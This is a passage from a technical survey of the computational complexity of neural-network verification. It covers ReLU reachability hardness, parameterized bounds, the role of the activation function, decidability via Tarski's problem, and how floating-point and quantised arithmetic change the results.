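**The fractal gadget.** A real verification question also includes numbers that are not valid encodings. To exclude them, Bournez and colleagues start from the function

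$$F(x)=\begin{cases}4x-1 & \text{if } ¼\le x<½,\\ 4x-3 & \text{if } ¾\le x\le 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the first base-4 digit of $x$ is 1 or 3, $F$ removes it. If the digit is 0 or 2, $F$ gives 1, and further applications also give 1 because $F(1)=1$. After $n$ applications, the result is 0 if and only if $x$ has exactly $n$ digits, all of them 1 or 3. For $n=2$, the valid encoding $\frac{7}{16}$ becomes $\frac{3}{4}$ and then 0, while the decimal 0.3 becomes 0.2 and then 1.

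Each further application of $F$ replaces every zero with two zeros close together, as in the construction of a Cantor set. Because the same small function is applied at every level, a network of width 2 can single out $2^n$ points with a number of layers proportional to $n$.

However, $F$ jumps from 1 to 0 at both ¼ and ¾, apart from the rounding of the endpoint values, so a ReLU network can only approximate it.

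Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep line over a short interval of length $\varepsilon$, just below ¼ and ¾. These lines create false zeros. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $n=2$, the input 0.2125 lies on the first steep line and becomes 0.75 and then 0, although its first base-4 digit is 0.

Every false zero lies close to a shorter encoding, in this case ¼, whose only digit is 1. The network therefore passes each input through a filter that reads $n$ digits and writes a 1 wherever a digit is missing. The filter turns 0.2125 into $\frac5{16}$, which has the digits 1, 1 and makes both variables true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this assignment makes some clause false, as every assignment does, so the false zero doesn't lead to a wrong answer.

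Usually the filter's result is only close to a valid encoding, and later layers can magnify the error exponentially. Bournez and colleagues therefore choose

$$\varepsilon=4^{-(m^2+m+2mn+2n+2)}.$$

For the four-variable formula with three clauses, this is $4^{-46}$, or about $2\times10^{-28}$. Writing it down takes fewer than a hundred bits, and in general the number of bits is polynomial in the size of the formula.

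The final output is the number of false clauses plus the result of the fractal gadget. This output is 0 for an input that encodes a satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, it is at least ½ for every input between 0 and 1. The network needs a fourth node in each layer to keep the gadget's result while it checks the clauses.

| Width | Only valid encodings as inputs | Any input from 0 to 1 |
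|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Bournez and colleagues conjecture that the problem is NP-hard even at width 2. At width 3, the obstacle is finding room to store the gadget's result. They tried storing it in $p$ before the first clause, but this fails for some inputs near the steep lines.

### Few inputs and few layers

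The width-4 network has only one input, but its number of layers grows in proportion to $mn$. If we fix both the number of inputs and the number of layers, REACH has a polynomial-time algorithm, however wide the layers are.

This is because most activation patterns never occur. With two inputs, each node in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane. With a hundred nodes, the lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the $2^{100}$ patterns occur inside the regions; any others occur only on the boundaries. With $d$ inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and $n$ of them create at most about $n^d$ regions.

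Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that extends this idea to deeper networks:

1. Divide the input space along the hyperplanes where nodes in the first hidden layer switch. Within each region, the layer's outputs are linear functions of the network's inputs.
2. Divide each region again along the hyperplanes where nodes in the next hidden layer switch, and repeat this for every hidden layer.
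3. In each final region, the whole network is linear. Use linear programming to check whether the region contains a permitted input with a desired output.

In a network with $d$ inputs, a hidden layer of width $n$ multiplies the number of regions by at most about $n^d$, so $h$ such layers give at most about $n^{hd}$ regions. This bound is polynomial in $n$ if $h$ and $d$ are constants, but it can be very large. With 100 nodes per layer, it is about $10^4$ for two inputs and one hidden layer, and about $10^{30}$ for five inputs and three hidden layers.

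Fixing only the number of inputs or only the number of layers does not make the problem solvable in polynomial time, unless P = NP. The network with $2n+m$ ReLU nodes has one hidden layer but an input for every variable. The width-4 network has one input but many layers. Froese and colleagues give another hard family with one input and wide layers. Like the width-4 network, these networks store several choices as digits of one number, but they need no fractal gadget because the part that checks the formula also rejects unsuitable values.

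### Can the exponent stay fixed?

An algorithm that takes $n^{hd}$ steps becomes much slower with every additional input. A running time such as $2^d\cdot N^3$, where $N$ is the size of the instance, would be better because the exponent of $N$ does not depend on $d$. For $d=10$ and $N=1000$, this is about $10^{12}$, while $N^d$ is $10^{30}$. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ if it has an algorithm that takes $f(d)\cdot N^k$ steps, for some function $f$ and constant $k$.

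Froese and colleagues found evidence that REACH has no such algorithm, even with one hidden layer. They proved that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. W[1] is a class of problems with a parameter that plays a role similar to NP's. If any W[1]-hard problem were fixed-parameter tractable, every problem in W[1] would be.

The proof uses a version of the friendship problem that Fortnow used to explain NP. Given a graph in which each node has one of $k$ colours, the question is whether some $k$ nodes, one of each colour, are all connected to one another. The network has one input per colour, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour. The number of inputs has to depend only on $k$, so a reduction with one input per node would not work.

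Suppose a graph has two red nodes, numbered 1 and 2, two green nodes, numbered 4 and 8, and one blue node, numbered 13. It has edges between 1 and 8, 1 and 13, 8 and 13, and 2 and 4. The network adds up two kinds of spikes, each with height 1:

- For each colour, a narrow spike at the number of every node of that colour. An input far from all these numbers adds nothing.
- For each pair of colours, a spike wherever the two inputs add up to the sum for an edge. The edge between 1 and 8, for example, gives a spike at 9.

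The input $(1,8,13)$ selects three nodes that are all connected to each other, so it gets three spikes for the nodes and three for the edges, for an output of 6. The input $(2,4,13)$ also gets three spikes for its nodes but only one for an edge, so its output is 4. In general, some input gives an output of $k+k(k-1)/2$ if the graph has $k$ nodes that are all connected to each other. Otherwise, every output is at least 1 lower.

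The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 were chosen so that all their pairwise sums are different, which means the sum identifies the edge. If the red nodes were numbered 1 and 2 and the green nodes 3 and 4, the sum 5 could come from either 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Suitable numbers exist for every graph and grow only polynomially with the number of nodes.

Each spike takes three ReLU nodes, so this example needs 27 nodes in its single hidden layer. Each node receives at most two inputs, and the weights are small whole numbers. Froese and colleagues conclude that restricting a network to sparse connections and small weights does not remove this kind of hardness either.

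The problem seems to get harder with more layers. The classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on form a hierarchy in which each class contains the one before. Froese and colleagues proved that the problem with $h$ hidden layers is W[$h$]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. They do not know whether it belongs to W[$h$], and even for one hidden layer they have not placed it in any level of the hierarchy.

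This kind of analysis can distinguish problems that have the same complexity in ordinary complexity theory. With one hidden layer, checking whether a network always gives different outputs for different inputs is coNP-complete, just like checking that it never gives a forbidden output. But the first problem is fixed-parameter tractable, because an algorithm solves it in $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial number of steps. This is probably no longer true with two hidden layers, because Froese and colleagues proved that finding two inputs with the same output is then W[1]-hard.

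### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

W[1]-hardness does not exclude a running time such as $N^{\sqrt d}$. The exponent would still grow with $d$, but for 100 inputs it would be 10 instead of 100. To exclude such algorithms, Froese and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which excludes $2^{o(n)}$ algorithms for 3SAT. They derived three lower bounds from it:

- For any fixed number of hidden layers, no algorithm takes $f(d)\cdot N^{o(d)}$ steps.
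- For networks with one input, no algorithm takes $f(h)\cdot N^{o(h)}$ steps.
- If both numbers vary, no algorithm takes $f(h,d)\cdot N^{o((h+d)^2)}$ steps.

They concluded that dividing the input space into regions is essentially the best possible method. The current version of their paper is dated 3 September 2026, and the following month Anthropic published the algorithm for 3SAT that refuted the hypothesis.

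The hypothesis still implies these three bounds, but that is no longer a reason to believe them. Refuting the hypothesis does not by itself give an $N^{\sqrt d}$ algorithm for REACH, so there is no reason to think the bounds are false either. Even when the hypothesis seemed safe, it did not rule out reducing the exponent by a constant factor, for example from $d$ to $d/2$. Froese and colleagues listed whether this could be done as an open question.

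The W[1]-hardness theorem still stands, because the reduction from the graph problem does not depend on how quickly anyone can solve 3SAT. Its consequences for algorithms depend on whether the problems in W[1] are fixed-parameter tractable. In September 2026, Froese and colleagues wrote that they are widely believed not to be. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this, so its refutation removes one argument for the belief, but does not by itself make any W[1]-hard problem fixed-parameter tractable.

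The NP-hardness results in this section do not depend on the hypothesis at all, so they stand unchanged.

That algorithm may not help us solve REACH faster. Since REACH is in NP, we can translate any instance into a 3SAT formula, but the formula has to encode the whole check, including the network's binary arithmetic, in true/false variables. It can therefore have far more variables than the network has ReLU nodes.

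Suppose a network has 100 ReLU nodes with 100 incoming weights each. A formula that uses 100 variables to describe each of the 10,000 multiplications has a million variables. A 3SAT algorithm that took $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps would meet the $2^{o(n)}$ bound, but it would take about $2^{50000}$ steps for a million variables. Trying every activation pattern of the original network requires solving at most $2^{100}$ linear programs.

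The reductions from 3SAT to REACH are much more compact, but they translate in the wrong direction for solving REACH with the new algorithm. That would require a much more compact translation from REACH to 3SAT, or adapting the algorithm's ideas to networks directly. For networks with few inputs and few layers, translating to 3SAT would be worse than counting regions, which already takes only polynomial time.

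## Does the choice of activation function matter?

The classic alternatives to ReLU are the S-shaped sigmoid, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Many transformers use SiLU or GELU, whose graphs look like ReLU's with a rounded corner. SiLU is $x\,\sigma(x)$, and GELU is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most $x$.

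REACH is NP-hard for all these functions, but for the smooth ones nobody has proved that it is in NP, or even that some algorithm always solves it. The table orders the known results, most of which Wurm proved in 2023. The networks may also contain identity nodes.

| Activation function | What is proved about REACH |
|---|---|
| Identity only | polynomial time |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value, step functions | NP-complete |
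| Non-linear polynomials, such as $x^2$ | $\exists\mathbb R$-complete |
| $e^x$, ELU, arctan, the Gaussian $e^{-x^2}$ | $\exists\mathbb R$-hard |
| Sigmoid, tanh, SiLU, GELU | NP-hard |

### Functions with straight pieces

REACH is a linear program if the network has only identity nodes. Wurm proved that it is NP-complete for every other piecewise linear activation function with rational coefficients. These include leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with 0, and the step function, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise.

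The proof of membership in NP hardly changes for other piecewise linear activation functions. The activation pattern now records which linear piece each node uses, and once it is fixed, the remaining problem is again a linear program. The coefficients of the pieces must be rational because they appear in that program.

The hardness proof again requires a gadget that excludes fractions. With a step function $H$, the condition $H(x-½)=x$ is enough, because $H$ outputs only 0 and 1. Wurm uses a general criterion from constraint satisfaction theory, by which linear programs become NP-hard if one adds a condition that holds at two rational points but fails on a whole stretch of the line between them. The graph of a bent or broken line gives such a condition.

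### Any curve is enough for NP-hardness

Wurm also proved NP-hardness for every non-linear function $f$ that is continuous on some interval. Such a function must have two rational inputs for which its value at the midpoint differs from the average of its values at the two ends. After rescaling, these inputs are 0 and 1. The gadget is

$$g(x)=f(x)+f(1-x)-f(0)-f(1).$$

It is 0 at $x=0$ and $x=1$, but not at $x=½$. With $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-½)$, this is exactly Sälzer and Lange's bool gadget.

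For the sigmoid, $g(½)$ is about 0.014. The sigmoid is strictly concave between 0 and 1, so $g$ is positive there, and the condition $g(x)=0$ leaves only 0 and 1 as values of $x$. The value $\sigma(1)$ is irrational, but a node with bias 1 and no incoming weights computes it, so the specification does not have to contain it. Adding up the literals in each clause, as in the earlier network with few connections, completes the reduction from 3SAT.

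If the activation function is not monotonic, the gadget may accept values other than the intended ones, but the general criterion covers that case. Wurm's theorem explicitly includes the formula for SiLU, and it also covers GELU because GELU is continuous and nonlinear.

### Why the membership proof fails

The activation-pattern proof works because only linear inequalities remain once the pieces are fixed. It does not apply to $x^2$, which has a single piece, because the constraints still contain squares.

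Squaring nodes allow a network to multiply, since

$$xy=\tfrac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big).$$

A network can combine such products to express any system of polynomial equations. Other non-linear polynomials also work, because $f(x+1)-f(x)$ has degree one lower than $f$, and repeating this eventually gives a quadratic.

REACH is therefore complete for the existential theory of the reals, $\exists\mathbb R$, as is verification with uncertain weights. REACH may thus be harder with polynomial activations than with ReLU, but it can still be solved, because every problem in $\exists\mathbb R$ has an algorithm that uses polynomial memory, though perhaps exponential time.

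The exponential function also produces products, because $e^s e^t=e^{s+t}$, so we can reuse the equations $a+b=c$ and $ab=1$ from the proof for uncertain weights. We give each unknown an input $t$ and an exponential node that outputs $e^t$. If $a=e^s$ and $b=e^t$, the equation $ab=1$ becomes $s+t=0$, which is a linear condition on the inputs. The equation $a+b=c$ is a linear condition on the outputs of the exponential nodes, so a single hidden layer is enough.

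Wurm lists several more $\exists\mathbb R$-hard cases, including ELU, which is exponential for negative inputs. The abstract mentions "various sigmoidal functions", and the proved cases include arctan, which is S-shaped. But the paper lists the standard sigmoid as an open question, and the best lower bound it gives for that function is NP-hardness.

A quadratic condition outside the network can leave the problem in NP. Wurm showed in 2026 that it is in NP to decide whether two inputs of a ReLU network can both lead to a given output region while lying more than $\delta$ apart in Euclidean distance. Once the activation patterns are fixed, the possible pairs of inputs form a region with flat sides. If the distance has a maximum there, it occurs at a corner, and corners have short descriptions. This problem has only one quadratic condition, whereas a network of squaring nodes doubles the degree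 at each layer and computes $x^{1024}$ after ten layers.

Other questions depend on the activation function in a similar way. Wurm found that the classification for ordinary safety questions also applies to monotonicity and counterfactual fairness. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2024) shows that training a network with a given activation function is equivalent to the existential theory of the reals extended with that function.

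### Sigmoids and Tarski's problem

Even checking one known input can be difficult with a sigmoid. On the input 1, a sigmoid node outputs 0.7310585…, whose digits never end or repeat. If an output differs from the limit in a specification, a program can determine which is larger by calculating enough digits. If the two are equal, the program may run forever. Wurm warned in 2024 that, for functions like the exponential, it might be impossible to determine which of two outputs is larger.

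A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer, however long it takes. REACH for ReLU networks is decidable because an algorithm can try every activation pattern. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no such algorithm for smooth activation functions. They connected the question to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s.

Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and quantifiers. In 2026, Bollig described it as unknown whether such an algorithm still exists if the statements may also use the exponential function. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that one does exist if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

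Isac and colleagues consider networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU, which is $\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+1)$. They prove that the verification problem, which asks whether some input and its output satisfy a given quantifier-free condition, is decidable if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

One direction is a direct translation. The equation $y=\sigma(x)$ is equivalent to

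$$y\,(e^x+1)=e^x,$$

and tanh and NLReLU have similar translations. The whole verification question then becomes a statement about real numbers and the exponential function, which Tarski's hoped-for algorithm could decide.

For the other direction, the network has to express multiplication and exponentials. Isac and colleagues first construct the logarithm. For $x\ge1$, it is simply $\mathrm{NLReLU}(x-1)$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, they use

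$$\ln x=\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\mathrm{NLReLU}(x).$$

For example, at $x=½$ the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which sum to −0.693, or $\ln ½$. A network cannot compute an inverse function directly, but a reachability problem can require an input $a$ with $\sigma(a)=x$. Logarithms then give products of positive numbers through $\ln a+\ln b=\ln(ab)$, and a case distinction handles the signs.

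The remaining obstacle is that statements in Tarski's problem can alternate between "for all" and "there exists", while verification is only about whether something exists. Isac and colleagues therefore use $e^{1/(1+x^2)}$ in place of $e^x$. Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that an algorithm for deciding statements with this function would also solve Tarski's problem, and that one can convert each such statement into a purely existential one.

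The theorem is narrower than the general result about smooth and piecewise-smooth activation functions described in the paper's introduction. The theorem's second direction needs NLReLU, and the paper leaves removing that function to future work. For networks with only sigmoid and ReLU nodes, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would imply that verification is decidable, but a negative answer would not settle whether it is. Verification is known to be decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

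### Allowing a tolerance

Engineers rarely care whether an output is exactly 1 or differs from 1 in the fiftieth decimal place. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, therefore study a version of reachability with a tolerance $\delta>0$:

- The answer must be yes if some permitted input gives an output within $\delta$ of the target region.
- The answer must be no if every permitted input gives an output more than $2\delta$ away from it.
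- In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

In this problem, called robust verification, the tolerance applies to the outputs, and the network still computes with exact real numbers rather than in finite-width arithmetic. This is different from the local robustness of a classifier.

The gap between $\delta$ and $2\delta$ means that a checker doesn't have to decide whether two numbers are exactly equal. Suppose $\delta=0.1$. The checker can calculate the output for a proposed input to within 0.025 and accept if the result is at most 0.15 from the target. If the true output is within 0.1 of the target, the calculated distance is at most 0.125, and if it is more than 0.2 away, the calculated distance is more than 0.175. The witness can be a rounded input, because a limit on the steepness of the activation function also limits the effect of rounding, so the problem is in NP.

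The problem is NP-hard for many activation functions, even in very narrow networks. Bournez and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete at width 6 for sigmoid, tanh, GELU, SiLU, ELU, softplus, arctan and the Gaussian. More generally, their result holds for any continuous, non-polynomial activation function that has a continuous, non-zero derivative at some point, as long as polynomial-time algorithms can calculate its values and bound its steepness.

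The proof uses a network with six nodes per layer to imitate a ReLU network of width 4. Four of the six nodes pass on stored numbers almost unchanged, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval. For example, $\tanh(0.01x)/0.01$ is about 0.499996 at $x=0.5$. The other two nodes approximate a ReLU. Later layers can magnify the approximation errors exponentially, but the required accuracy still takes only polynomially many digits.

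Isac and colleagues had already described reachability with a tolerance as NP-complete, citing the 2018 paper by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska. That paper's hardness proof is the one that confuses "some assignment" with "every assignment", so the new theorem also gives the earlier claim the support it lacked.

### What this means for GELU and SiLU

For GELU and SiLU, we can see more simply that a tolerance does not remove the hardness, because rescaling the weights brings both as close to ReLU as we like. SiLU differs from ReLU by at most 0.279 on any input, and GELU by at most 0.171. If we multiply a node's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, these errors shrink to 0.0028 and 0.0017.

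The earlier network with one hidden layer has an output that can reach $n/2$ exactly when a formula with $n$ variables is satisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output never exceeds $n/2-1$. To prove this, let $t_i$ be the distance from input $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the network's first sum is $n/2-\sum_i t_i$. Rounding the inputs gives an assignment that makes some clause false. If that clause has three different variables, its literals have the values $t_i$ for those variables, so its node subtracts at least 1 minus their sum. The output is therefore at most $n/2-1$.

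For the eight contradictory clauses on three variables, the target is 1.5 and the ReLU network never exceeds 0.5. The network has 14 hidden nodes, so the SiLU version with a factor of 100 never exceeds 0.54. This is at least 0.96 below the target, well beyond a tolerance of 0.2. For larger formulas, the factor only has to grow in proportion to the number of nodes to preserve this gap. The hardness therefore does not depend on outputs that nearly reach the target, and it remains after switching from ReLU to GELU or SiLU.

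Less is known about exact verification of GELU and SiLU networks. It is NP-hard, but the proof that the ReLU problem is in NP does not apply, so it is not known to be NP-complete. A positive answer to Tarski's problem would make it decidable for SiLU, because $y=x\,\sigma(x)$ is equivalent to $y(e^x+1)=x e^x$. This translation does not cover GELU, which is defined by an integral of the Gaussian, but it does cover the common approximation of GELU that uses tanh and a cubic polynomial, if the constants are rational.

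## Does rounded computer arithmetic make the problem easier?

Verifying sigmoid networks leads to Tarski's problem only because the theorems assume exact real numbers. Computers use finite-width arithmetic, which stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds the result of each operation. A network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a program could in principle try them all, whatever the activation function. In practice there are far too many to try. For example, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images of 784 pixels with 8 bits each.

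For ReLU networks, rounding usually leaves reachability NP-complete. It makes some special cases easier and others harder.

### How rounding changes the answer

A fixed-point format with $f$ fractional bits stores multiples of $2^{-f}$ within a limited range. A floating-point format stores a sign, some leading binary digits and an exponent, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with the numbers' magnitude.

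The answer to a reachability question can depend on the number format. The earlier network computes $3x$ for inputs between 0 and 1 and has to output exactly 1. In exact arithmetic, the answer is yes, because the input 1/3 works. With eight fractional bits, the inputs nearest to 1/3 are 85/256 and 86/256, which give 255/256 and 258/256, so the answer is no. In standard 32-bit floating point, the answer is yes again, because the stored number nearest to 1/3 is slightly too large but its product with 3 rounds to exactly 1.

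Rounding can invalidate a safety guarantee. Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated this on small image classifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They dimmed each image until a complete verifier only just certified it as robust, then took the permitted variation that came closest to changing the label and randomly altered its pixels by up to $2\times10^{-7}$. They tested 64 images with five ways of running each network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a variation that changed the label, although the verifier had ruled this out.

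Such failures seem to be rare unless someone looks for or causes them. Murray (2026) tested a verifier that calculates exactly and assumes that the network does too, in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false guarantees only at radii of about $2\times10^{-6}$ or less, and none for test images at the usual radii.

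Murray then added a million to every node in the last hidden layer of one network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier still guaranteed 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual radius, but Murray refuted 24 of those guarantees.

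The order of operations and the precision also affect the result. Calculated from left to right, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this sum as a hidden switch in a network that classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All ten verifier configurations they tested failed to detect the switch.

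### Settings and specifications

Alsmann and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- **Exact:** the network has rational weights and calculates without rounding.
- **Already quantised:** the weights, inputs and calculations all use one finite-width format, and the instance lists the weights in that format.
- **Format as input:** the instance contains a network with rational weights and, separately, the format in which to run it. This describes someone who downloads a network and chooses a precision for it.

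Specifications also come in two kinds. A linear specification is the usual list of linear inequalities. A bit-vector specification treats each number as a row of bits. It can combine rows bit by bit with "and", "or" and "not", and test whether two rows are equal. For example, it can require the last bit of a whole number to be 0, which no list of linear inequalities can do, because any list that allows 0 and 2 also allows 1.

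The table gives the complexity of reachability as Alsmann and colleagues state it.

| Setting | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | NP-complete | not considered |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point format as input | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point format as input, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
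| Any floating-point format as input | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The published proof does not fully support the last three entries in the "linear" column.

### Networks that are already quantised

Membership in NP is easier to prove for networks that use rounded arithmetic than for those that use exact arithmetic. The witness is an input, and each of its numbers takes as many bits as one of the network's weights, so its length is polynomial in the size of the problem. To check it, we run the network in the given number format and test the input and output specifications.

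The same argument works for sigmoid or GELU if the format comes with a fast routine for computing the function. Verifying the rounded network is then in NP, even though nobody knows whether verifying the exact network is decidable.

This assumes a fixed order of additions. If the order can vary with the hardware, the problem becomes whether some input and some order give a forbidden output. This is still in NP, because the witness can include the order. But even checking a single input may then be hard. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest sum is NP-hard.

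The problem remains NP-hard with rounded arithmetic because the reduction from 3SAT needs only the numbers 0, ½ and 1, which practical formats store exactly. The sums in the reduction are no larger than the number of clauses $n$, so about $\log_2 n$ bits are enough for the whole-number part, or ten bits for a formula with 1,000 clauses.

The ten bits can be reduced to three if the output specification checks each clause separately instead of adding the clauses up. Each clause has only three literals, so the integers from −4 to 3 are enough. Storing a network at very low precision therefore does not make verification easy in general.

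Rounding even makes one easy case hard. With real inputs, reachability for a network of identity nodes is a linear program. If the inputs must be whole numbers between 0 and 1, each is 0 or 1, and the input specification can express 3SAT clauses directly. For example, $X_1\vee\neg X_2\vee X_4$ becomes $x_1+(1-x_2)+x_4\ge1$. The problem is then NP-hard whatever the network computes.

On the other hand, rounding helps when there are few inputs. With $d$ inputs of $w$ bits each, there are $2^{dw}$ possible combinations of input values. A network with a single 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible values, and running it on all of them settles any question about its outputs. Reachability is NP-complete for width-4 networks with one real input, but that proof stores a whole truth assignment in the input, using two bits per variable, and a 16-bit input has room for only eight variables. For any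 fixed $w$, reachability is also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, whereas in exact arithmetic it is not, unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable.

### When the width is part of the input

If the number format is part of the problem instance, the instance includes the bit width, written in binary. Writing a width of one million takes 20 bits, but a single number of that width takes a million bits. A network input can therefore be exponentially longer than the instance.

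Alsmann and colleagues state in their Theorem 6 that reachability with linear specifications is still NP-complete in this setting. Their proof of NP-hardness is sound, since the reduction from 3SAT needs only a narrow number format. To prove membership in NP, they again guess an input and argue that one of polynomial length is enough. Their argument applies the fact that a solvable linear program has a short rational solution to the linear program for an activation pattern.

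That fact does not give the required bound. The linear program describes the exact network, which may behave differently from the rounded one, as the network $3x$ did. Besides, a short rational solution may not belong to the format at all. Suppose the format has a million fractional bits and the input specification is $x=1/3$. Rounding the specification to this format replaces 1/3 by the nearest number the format contains, which is

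$$0.010101\ldots01 \text{ in binary,}$$

with a million digits after the point. This is the only permitted input. The instance might take a hundred bits to write down, but its only witness of the kind the proof guesses takes a million.

The example does not refute Theorem 6, because "one third, rounded" is a short description of the input. Completing the proof requires showing that every yes answer has such a description, and that a program can check it without writing out all the digits.

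The gap doesn't affect verification in practice, because existing hardware normally uses widths of 64 bits or less. If the width is at most polynomial in the size of the rest of the instance, the guessed input is short enough for the proof to work. The proof also works if the instance gives the width in unary, with one symbol per bit. Otherwise, guessing the whole input shows only that the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose yes answers have witnesses of exponential length that can be checked in exponential time.

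### Bit-vector specifications and PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. It contains NP, because a program can try every witness one at a time, reusing the same memory. It also contains the polynomial hierarchy. A standard PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, where the formula may alternate between "for all" and "there exists" any number of times. Most complexity theorists expect PSPACE to be larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

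Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that reachability is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks with bit-vector specifications. Their reduction starts from quantified formulas such as

$$\forall u\;\exists e\;\forall v:\quad(u\vee e)\wedge(\neg u\vee\neg e\vee v).$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ have four combinations of values. The reduction gives each variable a row of four bits, one for each combination:

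| | $u=0,v=0$ | $u=1,v=0$ | $u=0,v=1$ | $u=1,v=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $v$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $e$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network generates the rows for $u$ and $v$ and reads the row for $e$ from its input. The value of $e$ may depend on $u$ but not on $v$, so the network keeps only the first two bits of that input and repeats them. The specification evaluates the formula on whole rows and requires the result to be 1111. Here the row 1010 for $e$ meets this requirement, so the formula is true.

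With $k$ variables under "for all", each row has $2^k$ bits. The reduction is still polynomial because the width $2^k$ takes only $k+1$ binary digits to write. But for $k=100$, no computer could store a single row.

Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than exact ones, although they noted that their specifications were more expressive than linear inequalities. Alsmann and colleagues reply that the richer specifications, not quantisation, cause the extra difficulty. Their own results show that such specifications are not enough alone, since the problem is NP-complete for networks that are already quantised. The extra difficulty also requires a width written in binary. It is less certain that it requires bit-vector specifications, because the evidence for that is Theorem 6.

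An earlier result about bit-vector formulas helps to explain what the network contributes. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere (2013), in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*, studied how hard it is to decide whether such a formula has a solution when widths are written in binary. The answer depends on whether the formula can shift rows sideways:

- Without shifts, the problem is NP-complete.
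- With shifts by one place, it is PSPACE-complete.
- With shifts by any constant number of places, it is NEXPTIME-complete.

Without shifts, the bit positions do not affect one another, so one can shorten a formula's million-bit variables to no more bits than the length of the formula. Shifts link the positions, and a network can shift bits even though the specifications in the network problem cannot. For example, multiplying by ½ moves every bit one place to the right and loses nothing if the last bit was 0.

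Henzinger and colleagues proved that their problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME, but left its exact complexity open. The result of Fröhlich and colleagues implies that it is NEXPTIME-complete, because a network in Henzinger's model can shift by any amount written in binary. To translate a bit-vector formula, we give each shifted term its own input, use the network to perform the shift, and put the rest of the formula in the specification. NEXPTIME is known to be larger than NP, so the problem in this model is not in NP.

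The networks of Alsmann and colleagues have no separate shift amounts, so a shift by a million places would need a weight of $2^{-1000000}$, which takes a million bits to write as a fraction. But the networks can use a weight of ½ to shift by one place, and such shifts are enough for PSPACE-hardness.

Other kinds of network can be this hard to verify even without enormous numbers. According to *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025), verifying quantised graph neural networks is PSPACE-complete even when the width is written in unary. In that problem, the unknown input is an entire graph rather than a list of numbers whose length the network fixes.

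### Checking one bit at a time

Alsmann and colleagues prove that PSPACE is also an upper bound for fixed-point formats. An algorithm can't store numbers with exponentially many bits, but it can guess them one bit at a time, starting from the right, and discard each bit after using it.

To check that $y=3x$, for example, it only has to remember a carry. Suppose $x=5$, or 0101 in binary:

| Bit of $x$, from the right | 3 × bit + old carry | Bit of $y$ | New carry |
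|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bits of $y$ are 1111, which is 15. The carry never exceeds 2, however long $x$ is.

The algorithm does this for all the nodes at once. The sign bit, which shows whether a node's sum is negative, is at the far left, and the algorithm reaches it last. It therefore guesses the activation pattern at the start and checks it at the end. In the same way, it guesses how each result will be rounded. Meanwhile, it checks the bit-vector specifications position by position. It needs to store only the current position, the carries, the guesses and a few other small values.

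Alsmann and colleagues describe this procedure as a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed set of states. The automaton has exponentially many states, but each has a short description. Reachability is then the question of whether the automaton accepts any sequence of bits, which is in PSPACE if a program can check each transition quickly.

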